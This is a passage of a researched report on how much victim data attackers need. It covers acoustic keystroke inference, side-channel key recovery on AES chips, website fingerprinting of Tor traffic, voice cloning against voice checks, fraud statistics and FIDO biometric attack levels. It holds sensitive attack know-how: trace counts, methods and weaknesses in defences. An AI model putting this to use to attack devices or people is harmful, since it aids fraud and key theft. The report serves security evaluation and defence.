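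The researchers estimated that the human-chosen passwords had 28 to 34 bits of entropy. Their random passwords had at least 52 bits. A password with 28 bits is as unpredictable as a random choice among about 270 million possibilities, and one with 52 bits is as unpredictable as a choice among about 4.5 quadrillion. For passwords, the paper reports only the gains from correction, not the success rates before it. If DECKER's errors were independent, it would get about 13% of ten-character passwords right at the first attempt on a new keyboard, but the results for sentences suggest that this rate would vary widely between keyboards.

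Maurya's model for continuous recordings had the same limit. On random strings, its character error rate was 31.2% without a language model and still about 27.9% with one. On ordinary text, the language model lowered the error rate to 8.1%.

A better recogniser can get round this limit, but a better language model can't, because a truly random password contains no pattern to predict. Zhuang and colleagues used the victim's ordinary English typing to train a recogniser for that person and keyboard. The recogniser could then identify keystrokes without relying on language patterns, so they found most random ten-letter passwords within 75 guesses.

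## Do attacks on chips and encrypted traffic still need training data from the target?

Attacks on chips and encrypted web traffic have never strictly needed labelled data from the target. An attacker who wants the secret key inside a smartcard can often buy another card of the same model, load a known key and study how the chip behaves. Similarly, an attacker targeting encrypted web traffic can visit the same websites as the victim. Keyboard attacks are harder to prepare in advance because the signal depends on the person typing as well as on the machine. For chips and web traffic, few-shot methods mainly reduce the work an attacker does beforehand, but on chips they can increase the amount of signal the attacker then has to record from the target.

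### Attacks with and without a copy of the chip

Most of the research concerns AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. The most common version of AES has a 16-byte key, and each byte has 256 possible values. There are far too many possible keys to try them all, but an attacker can use traces to work out the key one byte at a time. A trace is a recording of a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions during one encryption. Working byte by byte leaves only 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates to check.

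A non-profiled attack works directly on the target. The attacker knows the messages that the chip encrypts but not the key. For each possible value of a key byte, the attacker calculates what the chip would have been processing and checks whether the traces vary accordingly. The correct value should match best. This method needs no labelled data, because the attacker tries every possible set of labels. It has worked since the late 1990s, but it can require a great many traces from the target, possibly millions for a real-world product according to *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025).

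A profiled attack starts with a copy of the target. The attacker knows the copy's key, so they can calculate which value the chip was processing in each trace and use that value as the label. In a template attack, introduced in 2002, the attacker records the average trace for each value and how much the traces vary around it, then looks for the value that best fits the target's traces. Neural networks have since replaced templates in much of the research. If the profile were perfect, a single trace from the target could be enough to find its key.

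Attackers cannot always get a suitable copy of the target device. In *Weakly Profiling Side-channel Analysis*, Wu, Perin and Picek (2024) give the example of keys built into the iPhone's hardware. Users cannot set these keys on their own phones, so a profiled attack was not feasible, but other researchers recovered the keys with a non-profiled attack.

Evaluators nevertheless treat the profiled attack as the worst case. *Profiled Side-channel Analysis in the Efficient Attacker Framework* (Picek, Heuser and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual assumptions that the attacker has unlimited traces and computing power, and a copy of the chip whose keys they know or can choose. A chip that withstands this attacker should also withstand one without a copy. An evaluation laboratory can also meet these conditions more easily than a criminal, since it may have full control of a sample chip.

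Picek and colleagues argue that unlimited training data hides how good an attack is, because a weak method can compensate with more traces. They propose measuring the fewest training traces an attack needs to succeed. In their tests on a protected 8-bit chip, one carefully designed network reached its best performance with 30,000 training traces, and another needed only 20,000. However, the training and test traces used the same key, which a real attacker could not arrange.

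### When the copy differs from the target

Small manufacturing differences affect how chips of the same model use power, so a profile of one chip fits another less well. Researchers call this the portability problem, a form of domain shift. For years, most studies avoided it by training and testing on the same chip.

*Mind the Portability* (Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) measured how attacks are affected when the training chip or its key differs from the target's. The experiments used four copies of an 8-bit microcontroller running unprotected AES, with 10,000 or 40,000 training traces. When the training and target traces came from the same chip with the same key, the best networks needed about three traces from the target. Changing only the key made no difference to these networks. Changing only the chip raised the number to at least seven, and changing both raised it to a little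 over 60.

The usual tests understated the number of traces needed by a factor of about 20, because only an attack on a different chip with a different key is realistic. Sixty encryptions is still very few, and an attacker with physical access to such a chip could easily record them. The researchers deliberately chose favourable conditions, including an old manufacturing process that produces little variation between chips. They also cite an attack on a wireless keyboard's encryption that succeeded every time on the keyboard used for training but 28% of the time on another.

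Longer training raised accuracy on the training chip but hardly at all on a different one, because the network was learning the peculiarities of the first chip. Training on two copies of the chip worked much better. In one comparison, the attack then needed only two traces from the target instead of more than 20. In two of three experiments, the attack did as well as one trained on the target itself. In the third, the improvement was smaller.

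Electromagnetic signals vary more between devices than power use does, so attacks that rely on them need training data from more copies of the device. In *EM-X-DL*, Danial, Das and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 100,000 traces from each of ten 8-bit microcontrollers and tested it on ten others. Each prediction used an average of 20 measurements. The network identified the right key byte about 91% of the time, compared with over 99% when the training and test devices were the same. With only six training devices, accuracy on the remaining fourteen ranged from 10% to 75%, depending on which six the researchers chose. Collecting the million labelled training traces required no access to the target, but an attacker with fewer devices would have depended heavily on happening to have the right ones.

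Research groups usually train and test in one laboratory, which may hide further differences. In *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position*, Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues (2026) trained a network on electromagnetic traces from a chip in one country and tested it on a chip in another, with different equipment. The network still picked up information about the secret data, although much less than on the training chip. Training on traces from many positions over the chip gave better results on the second chip than training on about five times as many traces from the single best position.

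The same researchers had more difficulty with a chip that runs AES in dedicated hardware, which leaks less. Their model, trained on another chip of the same type, did not recover the full key from 128,000 traces. With more traces, it succeeded at some positions after about 660,000. An attacker who avoids collecting labelled data from the target may therefore still need prolonged access to it.

### Imaginary copies

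Buying a collection of chips and recording traces from them is expensive. In *s-MDM*, Sayadi, van Dijk and Jin (2026) tried to replace some of the chips with synthetic data. They trained a generator on real traces from two circuit boards, then used it to simulate traces from boards with somewhat different electrical characteristics. They used no traces from the target in training.

They tested the method on a board nearly identical to the training boards and on a board with a different layout and a different kind of measurement. The table gives the number of traces needed to recover a key byte. If an attack failed or the researchers reported only its final result, the table instead gives the average rank of the correct value. A rank of 0 means the correct value came first, and guessing gives an average of 127.5.

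| Training data | Nearly identical board | Different board, in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| One board | Not recovered (rank 18.4) | Ranks 36.3, 18.0 and 17.0 |
| Two boards | 586 traces | Ranks 25.5, 1.0 and 235.5 |
| Three boards | 109 traces | Ranks 146.4, 239.1 and 243.8 |
| Two boards and synthetic traces | Not recovered (rank 5.7) | Ranks 0.4, 0.7 and 3.3 |

Training on real boards worked better when the target closely resembled them. On the different board, adding a third real board to the training set made the results worse than guessing, while the synthetic traces brought the correct value close to the top of the list every time. The different board's signal was much clearer than the training boards' signals, so noise does not explain the failures. The networks had apparently learned patterns that did not apply to the different board.

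This test was small and used unprotected AES and only one board of the different type, so it does not show that synthetic copies work in general. Portability is still an open problem. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026), published in November, calls it "a central challenge" and lists three existing remedies: combining traces from several devices, learning features that do not vary between devices, and fine-tuning on data from the target.

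Fine-tuning again requires training data from the target. According to Sayadi and colleagues, many methods that match features across devices also need traces from the target during training, though these can be unlabeled. An attacker has to record the target at some point anyway, so this may not require additional access, but the attacker can't finish the model before getting access to the target.

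### Fewer training traces, more traces from the target

In *TripletPower*, Wang, Dani and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce the number of labelled traces directly, with a triplet network. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who studied voice cloning.) Like a prototypical network, a triplet network learns an embedding that keeps examples with the same label close together, but it does so by comparing three examples at a time, two with the same label and one with a different one. The attacker can then label a new trace using the labelled traces nearest to it.

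The researchers trained this network and a standard one on data from an 8-bit chip running unprotected AES, then attacked one key byte on a second chip with a different key.

| Labelled traces from the copy | Traces needed from the target, triplet network | Traces needed from the target, standard network |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4,988 | Not recovered |
| 500 | 1,478 | Not recovered |
| 1,000 | 122 | Not recovered |
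| 4,000 | 45 | 43 |
| 16,000 | 34 | 13 |

With 250 training traces instead of 4,000, the attacker records 3,750 fewer traces from a chip they own but needs over 4,900 more from the chip they are attacking. This is usually a bad trade, since an attacker can record a copy at leisure but may have only a short time with the target. A training set of 1,000 traces is a better compromise. The trade was less unfavorable on a 32-bit chip, where the triplet network needed 695 traces from the target after training on 250. The standard network failed until it had 8,000 training traces, and then needed only 17 from the target.

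The triplet network was not pretrained on data from other chips, so this is learning from little data rather than few-shot adaptation of a pretrained model. The method reduces the number of traces needed from the copy of the device, so headlines such as "only 250 traces" are easy to misread as describing how long an attacker needs with the victim's device.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version that needs no copy. They trained 256 networks on unlabelled traces from the target, each using labels derived from one possible value of the key byte. Only the correct value produces labels that fit the traces, so the network trained on those labels should make the best predictions. On the 8-bit chip, this worked with 525 traces. The method resembles the keystroke attacks that guess labels from the target's own typing, except that here the attacker can try every possibility.

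Training the 256 networks for a single key byte took an estimated 3.9 days on one machine. The attacker could use the same traces for the other 15 bytes, but at that rate the whole key would take about two months. More machines would shorten this, so computing time is a weaker obstacle than a need for more traces.

### Using known messages as labels

Wu and colleagues found a less demanding way to train on the target itself. They call it "weakly profiling" because it trains a model as a profiled attack does, but without a copy of the chip. The attacker knows the message but not the secret value the chip is processing. As long as the key stays the same, each value of a message byte corresponds to exactly one secret value, so the message byte can serve as the label. The trained network then tends to confuse messages whose secret values produce similar signals. Different keys would produce different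 patterns of confusion, so the attacker looks for the key whose expected pattern best matches the network's.

The labels take no extra work to obtain, but the traces all come from the target. The attack used 30,000 traces from each of four public datasets and 40,000 from a fifth. Four of the datasets came from chips with some protection. Three of those four involved masking, which mixes random numbers into the calculation so that the leak no longer depends directly on the secret. The attack recovered the key byte on all five datasets. With 5,000 training traces it succeeded on one dataset, with 10,000 it succeeded on three, and with 20,000 it succeeded on four.

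Once trained, the model could sometimes identify the key byte from a single trace. It did so on a smartcard protected by random delays, where the next-best method without a copy needed 2,541 traces. But the attacker would already have recorded 30,000 traces from that smartcard to train the model, so the attack requires access to many more traces than one.

Wu and colleagues' method also did better than an ordinary profiled attack in seven of ten comparisons using the same network design. They expect the profiled attack to do better with enough data and good tuning, and they note that the best published profiled attacks can break some of the same datasets with a single trace. Training on the target still has the advantage that differences between the target and a copy cannot affect the model. Someone with long access to one device may therefore prefer it, while someone with many copies and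 a few minutes near the target would not.

### A general model still needs a copy

In voice cloning, one pretrained model can imitate people whose voices were not in its training data. The nearest equivalent for chips would attack an unfamiliar chip after a few labelled examples, or none. *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2023) describes GPAM, a Google system that is general in a more limited sense. One network design can learn to attack different ciphers and protections without an expert adapting it each time, but it still had to be trained again for every target.

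GPAM was trained on four versions of a digital signature system, using between 57,344 and 194,544 traces from one chip, and tested on another chip of the same type. It had to identify bytes of a secret number that the chip uses to make each signature. A random guess at the first byte is right 0.4% of the time.

| Protection | Training traces from the copy | First byte identified |
|---|---|---|
| None against power analysis | 57,344 | 100% |
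| Masking by addition | 194,544 | 78.8% |
| Masking by multiplication | 122,880 | 66.2% |
| Both kinds of masking | 122,880 | 8.6% |

Partial information was enough to recover the private signing key from all three masked versions. The researchers combined GPAM's most confident predictions with a known mathematical technique, starting with about 7,800 signatures from the second chip.

When both kinds of masking were used together, GPAM learned almost nothing with fewer than 110,000 training traces. Bursztein and colleagues concluded that the amount of data, not the size of the network, limited its performance. Better protection can therefore increase the data an attacker needs, even when it does not stop the attack.

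The attack's accuracy depends on what the attacker knows about the copy, as well as on the number of training traces. In the tests above, the training data included the random numbers that the copy used for masking. A chip's designers can record these numbers, but someone who buys the chip in a shop usually cannot. Without them, accuracy against masking by addition fell from 78.8% to the level of guessing. Accuracy against masking by multiplication fell to 22.8%, which is still far better than guessing.

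The pretrained model in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* is closer to the few-shot methods used for voices, but it still needs a few labelled traces for each new task. A universal model for chips would also have to handle more varied targets than a voice-cloning model does, because human voices all come from similar bodies, while two chips can run the same cipher in quite different ways.

### Recognising websites in encrypted traffic

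Encryption hides the contents of a web page from someone watching the connection, but not the size, timing and direction of the data packets. Pages differ in their text, images and scripts, so each tends to produce its own pattern. In website fingerprinting, an attacker uses these patterns to work out which page a person is visiting. Much of the research concerns Tor, a network that hides users' browsing by passing their traffic through several relays. The attacker might be an internet provider or Wi-Fi operator, who can see the traffic between the user and the first relay.

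The attacker makes the labelled data by visiting the pages and recording the traffic. The only data they need from the victim is the traffic they want to identify. Protecting the victim's past browsing data would therefore do little to prevent the attack.

The difficulty is keeping the training data up to date. News pages change every hour, websites are redesigned, and the same page can produce a different traffic pattern on another browser or a slower connection. An attacker who monitors 1,000 pages and needs 100 examples of each must make 100,000 visits, then repeat many of them when the pages change. If five examples of each page are enough, the first round takes 5,000 visits.

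Sirinam, Mathews and colleagues (2019) showed in *Triplet Fingerprinting* that five examples of each website could be enough. They trained a triplet network on existing traffic data, then gave it the new examples of the websites it had to recognise. The attack was at least 85% accurate even when the original training data and the test data were collected several years apart on different networks. Unlike *TripletPower*, this is few-shot adaptation in the full sense, because the network keeps what it learned from other websites. The main benefit is easier upkeep, since the attacker can replace a website's five examples when they become outdated without retraining the network.

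Most tests of website fingerprinting have used visits made by researchers' own software, which are more uniform than real browsing. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) instead used real Tor traffic collected at an exit relay, the last relay before the open internet, where the destination is visible and can be used as the label. An attacker could run such a relay and collect realistic examples from other users rather than the victim. An adapted version of *Triplet Fingerprinting* was more than 95% accurate when monitoring five popular websites, but less than 80% accurate with 25. Cherubin and colleagues concluded that an attacker probably could not monitor more than a small set of websites in practice.

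Researchers have also pretrained large networks on unlabelled traffic, as developers pretrain language models on text, and reported accuracies of up to 98% in sorting encrypted traffic by application or service. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) re-examined such models and found that flawed data preparation had let them use accidental clues to the right label that would not be available in real use. Without those clues, the models performed poorly. The high scores are therefore not good evidence that pretraining has removed the need for fresh labelled traffic.

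### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if the page it looks for is rarely visited. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of visits to a page that accounts for one visit in 1,000, and raises a false alarm on 1% of visits to other pages. It would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one.

Out of 100,000 visits, 100 are to the page, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 visits produce 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are right:

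99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

Lowering the false alarm rate increases the share of correct alarms far more than raising the detection rate does. Catching all 100 visits would leave that share at about 9%, whereas cutting false alarms to 0.01% of other visits would raise it to about 91%. Few-shot training reduces the number of examples needed to build the detector but doesn't change how rarely people visit the page.

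The calculation is less reassuring for someone the attacker already suspects. If one in ten of that person's visits is to the page, the original detector's alarms are right about 92% of the time. Confirming a suspicion about one person is therefore much easier than searching everybody's traffic for visitors to a rare page.

Repeated alarms about the same person don't always add much evidence. If the victim's favourite news page resembles the monitored page, it may set off a false alarm every day. Attacks on chips benefit more reliably from repetition because the key stays the same from one encryption to the next. With 500 training traces, the triplet network in Wang and colleagues' study labelled only about 30% of the second chip's traces correctly, but combining 1,478 traces was enough to identify the key byte.

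## What still limits an attacker who needs little data?

An attacker who can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech still has to obtain that speech, and then get the clone past checks that don't depend on how much data went into it. Some of these obstacles are strong, but several are weaker than they look.

### Getting a usable sample

The need for a reference sample hardly limits an attacker whose victim speaks in public or posts videos. Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could record the victim at a presentation or an online meeting, or copy speech from social media. Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* that the security company McAfee made a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker from a three-second clip. It is unclear what this percentage measures, but Wang and colleagues also succeeded in most attempts with five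 seconds of clean speech. Background noise was a much bigger problem for them, so poor recording quality protects people more than a shortage of recordings does.

A caller trying to defraud a family also needs to know a relative's phone number and who is related to whom, and no voice model supplies this information.

### Consent checks at cloning services

The attacker also needs a voice-cloning system, and the companies that sell these systems could refuse to copy a voice without the speaker's permission. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) assessed six popular services. Four of them (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) let the organisation's researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio, and only required users to tick a box stating that they had the legal right to do so. Descript and Resemble AI had made unauthorised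 cloning harder, but NBC Miami reported that users could easily bypass the safeguards at five of the six services, so the checks at one of these two may also have been weak.

Proof News reporters had found much the same in June 2024. For *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent*, they tried eight services and got around the few technical hurdles fairly easily. ElevenLabs told them that it checked users' voices only in the professional version of its service, and they had used the cheaper one.

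In April 2026, Senator Margaret Hassan sent letters from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asking companies including ElevenLabs and Lovo how they confirm a speaker's consent. Her questions mention that ElevenLabs blocks the cloning of certain public figures, which does not protect private people.

Both tests are more than a year and a half old, and the companies may have tightened their rules since. But even if every company had perfect consent checks, attackers could still use open-source systems, which anyone can run without a company's involvement. Four of the five systems in Wang and colleagues' study were open source, and the most successful system against each of the three open-source voice checkers was one of those four. Consent checks can deter casual misuse and may leave a record of who made a clone, but they do little to stop a determined attacker.

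### Getting close enough

A side-channel attacker still has to capture the victim's signal, and for chips this is often the strongest remaining obstacle. Measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions usually requires possessing the device or placing a probe very near it. With a well-prepared profile, an attacker can need measurements of only a few dozen encryptions on an unprotected chip, but the harder chip that Bursztein and colleagues tested would have required more than brief access.

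Distance protects typing much less. In Maurya's tests on new people and new keyboards, an attacker could listen over an internet call from another country and lose only about 11 percentage points of accuracy. But the victim has to type during the call with the microphone on.

For encrypted web traffic, the attacker's position on the network matters more than physical distance. An internet provider can already observe the traffic, while a stranger elsewhere on the internet generally cannot.

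### Live checks

A live check requires a response that the attacker could not have prepared. Wang and colleagues' results at a bank show that, for voice checks, having to say a new string of digits is no longer much of an obstacle.

Random gestures worked better against fake faces. Only two of Firc and colleagues' 72 attacks passed, although with so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. A company that adopted this system would need another way to let in genuine customers the system rejected.

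A conversation is also a kind of live check, because the caller has to respond to whatever the other person asks. The Joint Economic Committee's letters cite researchers at the security company NCC Group, who found in 2025 that people with limited money and skill could convert their voice into someone else's in real time. However, in Wang and colleagues' tests, systems that convert one voice into another did much worse than those that turn text into speech. They did not test conversion during a live call, but their results suggest that an attacker may have to choose between imitating a voice closely and conversing freely.

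### Limits on attempts

Most login systems lock an account after a certain number of failures. If every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, whoever the victim is, the share of victims compromised within n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the bank, 45.37% of attempts with the best system succeeded. By the formula, the attack would succeed against 1 − 0.5463³, or about 84%, of customers within three attempts. The table compares such predictions with what Wang and colleagues observed.

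| Voice checker and cloning system | People | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, system A | 18 | 45.37% | 3 | 84% | 69.45% |
| Bank, system B | 18 | 31.48% | 3 | 68% | 66.67% |
| WeChat, system A | 18 | 30.00% | 10 | 97% | 57.36% |
| WeChat, system B | 18 | 24.17% | 10 | 94% | 80.56% |
| iFLYTEK, a conversion system | 469 | 27.21% | 10 | 96% | 42.43% |

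The observed figures fall short because failures cluster by victim, so further attempts add less than the formula predicts.

The bank's results would not establish this on their own. With 18 volunteers, the formula predicts about 15 compromised accounts for system A, and 12 or 13 could be bad luck. System B's result is almost exactly as predicted. The WeChat gap for system A is too large for chance, and the iFLYTEK result comes from a much bigger group. (The 57.36% cannot be an exact share of 18 people, even averaged over the two kinds of speech sample in the study, but the nearest possible values give the same picture.)

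A simplified model shows how clustering affects an attempt limit. Suppose system A can never imitate some people well enough for WeChat and has the same chance of success with everyone else. To match both observed figures, it would have to fail every time with about 43% of people and succeed in about 52% of attempts with the rest. The 30% average would then greatly overstate the danger to the first group and understate it for the second.

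On the same assumptions, cutting the limit from ten attempts to three would lower the share of people compromised only from 57% to 51%. If each attempt had the same chance of success against everyone, the share would drop from 97% to 66%. When failures are concentrated among certain people, those whom a system can imitate well tend to be compromised within the first few attempts, so a limit has to be very tight to protect them.

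People also cannot count on being in the safer group. Fewer of system B's individual attempts succeeded than system A's, but system B got into more WeChat accounts within ten attempts, so it got into some volunteers' accounts that system A did not.

Attempt limits also protect one chosen person better than they protect a whole population, because an attacker who doesn't care whose account it is can move on to another after reaching the limit on one, as with Liu and colleagues' PIN attack.

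### Additional authentication factors

A cloned voice does not give an attacker the code that the bank has sent to the customer's phone. A second factor like this should therefore be one of the strongest obstacles, although Wang and colleagues did not test the bank's second factor.

Crime reports show that criminals get around such checks, mostly without imitating the customer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 971 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center about SIM swaps. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to another phone, which then receives any codes sent by text message. Only 14 of these complaints mentioned AI.

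The FBI also counted about 4,700 account takeovers, with losses of $359.7 million, and in a related warning it described criminals who pose as a financial institution's support staff. These callers don't need to sound like the customer or anyone the customer knows, because they can try to talk the customer into handing over a code.

### Knowing whether the answer is right

An attacker who infers hidden information often doesn't learn whether the inference is correct, because they lack the labels needed to check it. This is less of a problem for an attacker who plays a cloned voice to a login system, since the system's response shows at once whether it worked.

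Cipher keys are an exception to attempt limits. An attacker who has one message and its encrypted form can test as many candidate keys as they like on their own computer, because a wrong key will produce the wrong result. A password or PIN usually has to be entered into the real login system, where the attempt limit applies. Locking the account after three failures would have stopped some of Zhuang and colleagues' attacks on random passwords, which relied on trying alternatives for uncertain keystrokes.

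An attacker could once judge a reconstruction of ordinary text by whether it made sense, but language models have made this check less useful. They tend to replace nonsense with something fluent, so a wrong name or amount may look as convincing as a right one. In Maurya and colleagues' experiment, more than a quarter of the sentences still contained an error after GPT-4's corrections.

Recognition has the same difficulty. Most alarms about a rarely visited web page can be false, and the attacker cannot tell from the traffic which ones are. Even Lermen and colleagues, who had time and no need for secrecy, could not fully confirm the names their system proposed for anonymous scientists.

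How much this uncertainty matters depends on the consequences of a mistake. It is a serious obstacle for someone who wants to expose or blackmail one particular person, but much less of a problem for a criminal who can act on a thousand guesses and ignore the failures.

### What the FBI counted in 2025

If attackers need less data than before and the remaining obstacles are uneven, we might expect more people to be harmed. The best available count is in the FBI's April 2026 report. The bureau received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893,346,472. That was 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

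The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". That definition could include a person who lost money on a fake investment in an AI company, even if the criminals used no AI, but it leaves out anyone who never suspected that the voice on the phone was synthetic.

The FBI did not use this label in earlier years, so the figures cannot show a rise. The figures also have an unexplained gap. The bureau assigns each complaint to exactly one type of crime, but its breakdown of AI-related complaints by type adds up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million.

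The table gives the AI-related share for some of the main types.

| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632.0 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $19.5 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
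| Government impersonation | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier, sometimes by phone, to redirect a company's payments. The confidence and romance category includes "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice mimics a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams, or about 0.6% of all AI-related losses.

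Only some of this fraud depends on how much data an attacker needs about a particular person. In *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, Ferraro (2026), a lawyer who formerly advised the US Secretary of Homeland Security, distinguishes three kinds of scam. Some broadcast a fake celebrity or doctor to a wide audience. Others contact one victim in the name of a bank or tax office. A third kind imitates someone the victim knows. Few-shot cloning matters most for the third, because there were always hours of celebrity speech to copy, and a fake tax inspector can use any suitable voice without a reference sample. The investment scams that make up most of the AI-related losses mainly use chatbots and videos of well-known people.

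Other estimates of AI's share of scams differ widely. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance in which 12% of reported scams involved AI or a deepfake, compared with 2.2% of complaints to the FBI. Ferraro cites a late-2024 survey by the company Hiya, which estimated that 26% of UK residents had received a deepfake call within a year and that 40% of those had been scammed. That would mean about one resident in ten was scammed by a deepfake call that year. Hiya's figures depend on people knowing which calls were fake, and the listeners in Wang and colleagues' study could barely tell the best clones from real speech.

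Nobody knows the total amount lost either. The Gallup survey put losses to scams at roughly $68 billion in 2025, over three times the FBI's total. The Consumer Federation of America's *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026) puts true losses at 7 to 25 times the reported amount, which would be at least $147 billion.

### A faked kidnapping in California

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. Arshad recounts that a man told her a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played what sounded like the daughter crying and apologising, then cut it off. He asked whether anyone was with Del Mastro and told her not to speak. She followed his instructions for five hours, wiring $5,400 to Mexico from several places. Finally, he sent her to a grocery store to collect her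 daughter. Del Mastro couldn't find her there, so she phoned her daughter and learned that she had been at work all day.

Del Mastro testified in July at *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), a Senate Special Committee on Aging hearing on fraud against older people. According to IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026), she told the senators that it was "absolutely" her daughter's voice. Although the case is unusually well documented, the press accounts mention no recording or forensic analysis. Her certainty is good evidence that the imitation worked on her, but it does not establish how the criminals made it or whether they had a sample of her daughter's speech.

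Even a conviction may not establish whether a scammer used voice cloning. A New York man went to prison in 2025 for taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The Joint Economic Committee's letters treat this as a case of voice cloning, but the newspaper report they quote attributes that claim to the victims.

### Has cheap cloning caused more harm?

This evidence may mean that cheap cloning has widened the range of people criminals can imitate, since a short video of an ordinary office worker may now be enough. In Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), Rahul Sood of Pindrop, which sells fraud detection, says the scams are not new but that their pace and believability have changed fundamentally.

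The fraud against the engineering firm Arup is the best single case for this reading. In 2024, one of its finance workers in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer and other fake colleagues. The worker had first suspected phishing but put the doubts aside because the people on the call looked and sounded right, which suggests the fraud would have failed without the imitation.

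On the other reading, most such fraud works through fear and urgency, and would succeed even with a poor imitation. Criminals posed as grandchildren in trouble long before they could clone a voice. The call to Del Mastro fits this reading too. The voice spoke only briefly and was distorted by crying, which would make a poor copy hard to notice. Then a man took over and kept her too frightened and busy to check. Ferraro describes an early case from February 2020, in which a Pennsylvania lawyer heard what he took to be his son and nearly sent $9,000 in bail money. He stopped only because his real son phoned.

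The FBI's totals somewhat support the second reading. Reported losses from all internet crime grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before Microsoft introduced its three-second cloning system. Since then they have grown by 21% to 33% a year. But cryptocurrency and investment fraud dominate these totals, so even a large rise in family scams would not be visible.

No experiment has settled how much voice cloning adds to fraud. All 14 students in Wenger and colleagues' interviews heard a cloned voice, so we can't know how many would also have given their student number to a bad imitation. On the present evidence, cloning seems to help fraud that imitates a known person, but to be a minor factor in most of the money that people reported losing in 2025. The second conclusion is less certain because it relies on victims to recognise AI. The FBI argues that many don't, because AI-related investment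 losses are much smaller than investment losses overall, but that difference would also appear if most investment scams used no AI.

The FBI has no category for keystroke or chip attacks, so they would barely show up in any of these figures. Someone whose password leaked through the sound of their typing would notice only a stolen account, and would probably report identity theft or a personal data breach. The 67,456 complaints about personal data breaches in 2025 may or may not include such cases. Listening to a keyboard leaves no trace on the computer, so an investigator might find no evidence of the attack.

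Ordinary criminals are unlikely to use side-channel attacks for mass fraud because they have easier methods. The FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing, in which the criminal simply asks for the password or other information. These complaints are much weaker evidence about the choices of an intelligence agency that wants to read one person's typing, or a counterfeiter who needs the key inside one smartcard.

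## Which security standards still assume that victim data is hard to get?

An intelligence agency can carry out attacks that most criminals can't, so many security standards rate products by how difficult an attack they must withstand. If a rating is based on the assumption that recordings or photographs of the victim are hard to get, it can become outdated without any change to the product.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless login, still partly assumes that victim data is hard to get. The US standards agency NIST rejects this assumption. Smartcard evaluators mostly ask about a different kind of data, taken from copies of the chip.

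### Six factors and three levels

Version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets out how laboratories should test fingerprint, face, eye and voice recognition. It rates attacks using six factors from BEAT, a European project on evaluating biometric systems.

| Factor | Steps, from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day, up to a week, up to a month, longer |
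| Expertise | Layman, proficient, expert, several experts |
| Knowledge of the product | Public, restricted, sensitive, critical |
| Access to the product | Easy, moderate, difficult |
| Equipment | Standard, specialised, bespoke |
| Access to the biometric characteristic | Immediate, easy, moderate, difficult |

The last factor is how hard it is to get the target's photograph, fingerprint or voice, so it covers the victim-specific data requirement. The FIDO Alliance leaves out knowledge of the product and access to it, since an attacker can easily buy the product and study it. It uses the other four factors to sort attacks into Levels A, B and C.

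FIDO assigns an attack the level of its hardest factor. If a layman could carry out an attack in an afternoon on an ordinary laptop, but FIDO considered the necessary recordings difficult to get, the attack would be at Level C, the hardest. A single outdated assumption about the victim's data can therefore cause FIDO to overrate an attack's difficulty.

BEAT also scores each attack twice, once for working out how to do it and once for carrying it out against a victim. FIDO does not make this distinction, even though an attacker with a pretrained model does most of the work before choosing a victim.

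The levels determine what a laboratory tests. For certification, the laboratory chooses six kinds of Level A attack and eight of Level B, and makes a fake of each kind for each of 15 people. It presents each fake ten times, which gives 150 trials per kind of attack. To earn the lower of FIDO's two grades for resisting fakes, a product may accept the fake in at most 22 of the 150 trials for each kind of attack, and to earn the higher grade, in at most ten.

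Laboratories do not test Level C attacks, so moving an attack from C to B makes it eligible for testing. Moving it from B to A makes less difference, because both levels have the same pass mark.

### Where FIDO places voice synthesis

Version 4.1 covers voice attacks in a summary table, a longer description and a list of examples. The table lists voice synthesis only at Level C, as a "sophisticated voice synthesizer". It associates this level with more than seven days' work, experts, specialised or bespoke equipment, and long, high-quality recordings of the victim. A designer who read only the table could conclude that voice cloning is beyond most criminals.

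The longer description puts "readily available" synthesisers at Level B if they can copy a voice from a recording and use that voice to say anything. The list of examples also describes these tools as inexpensive and needing only short recordings.

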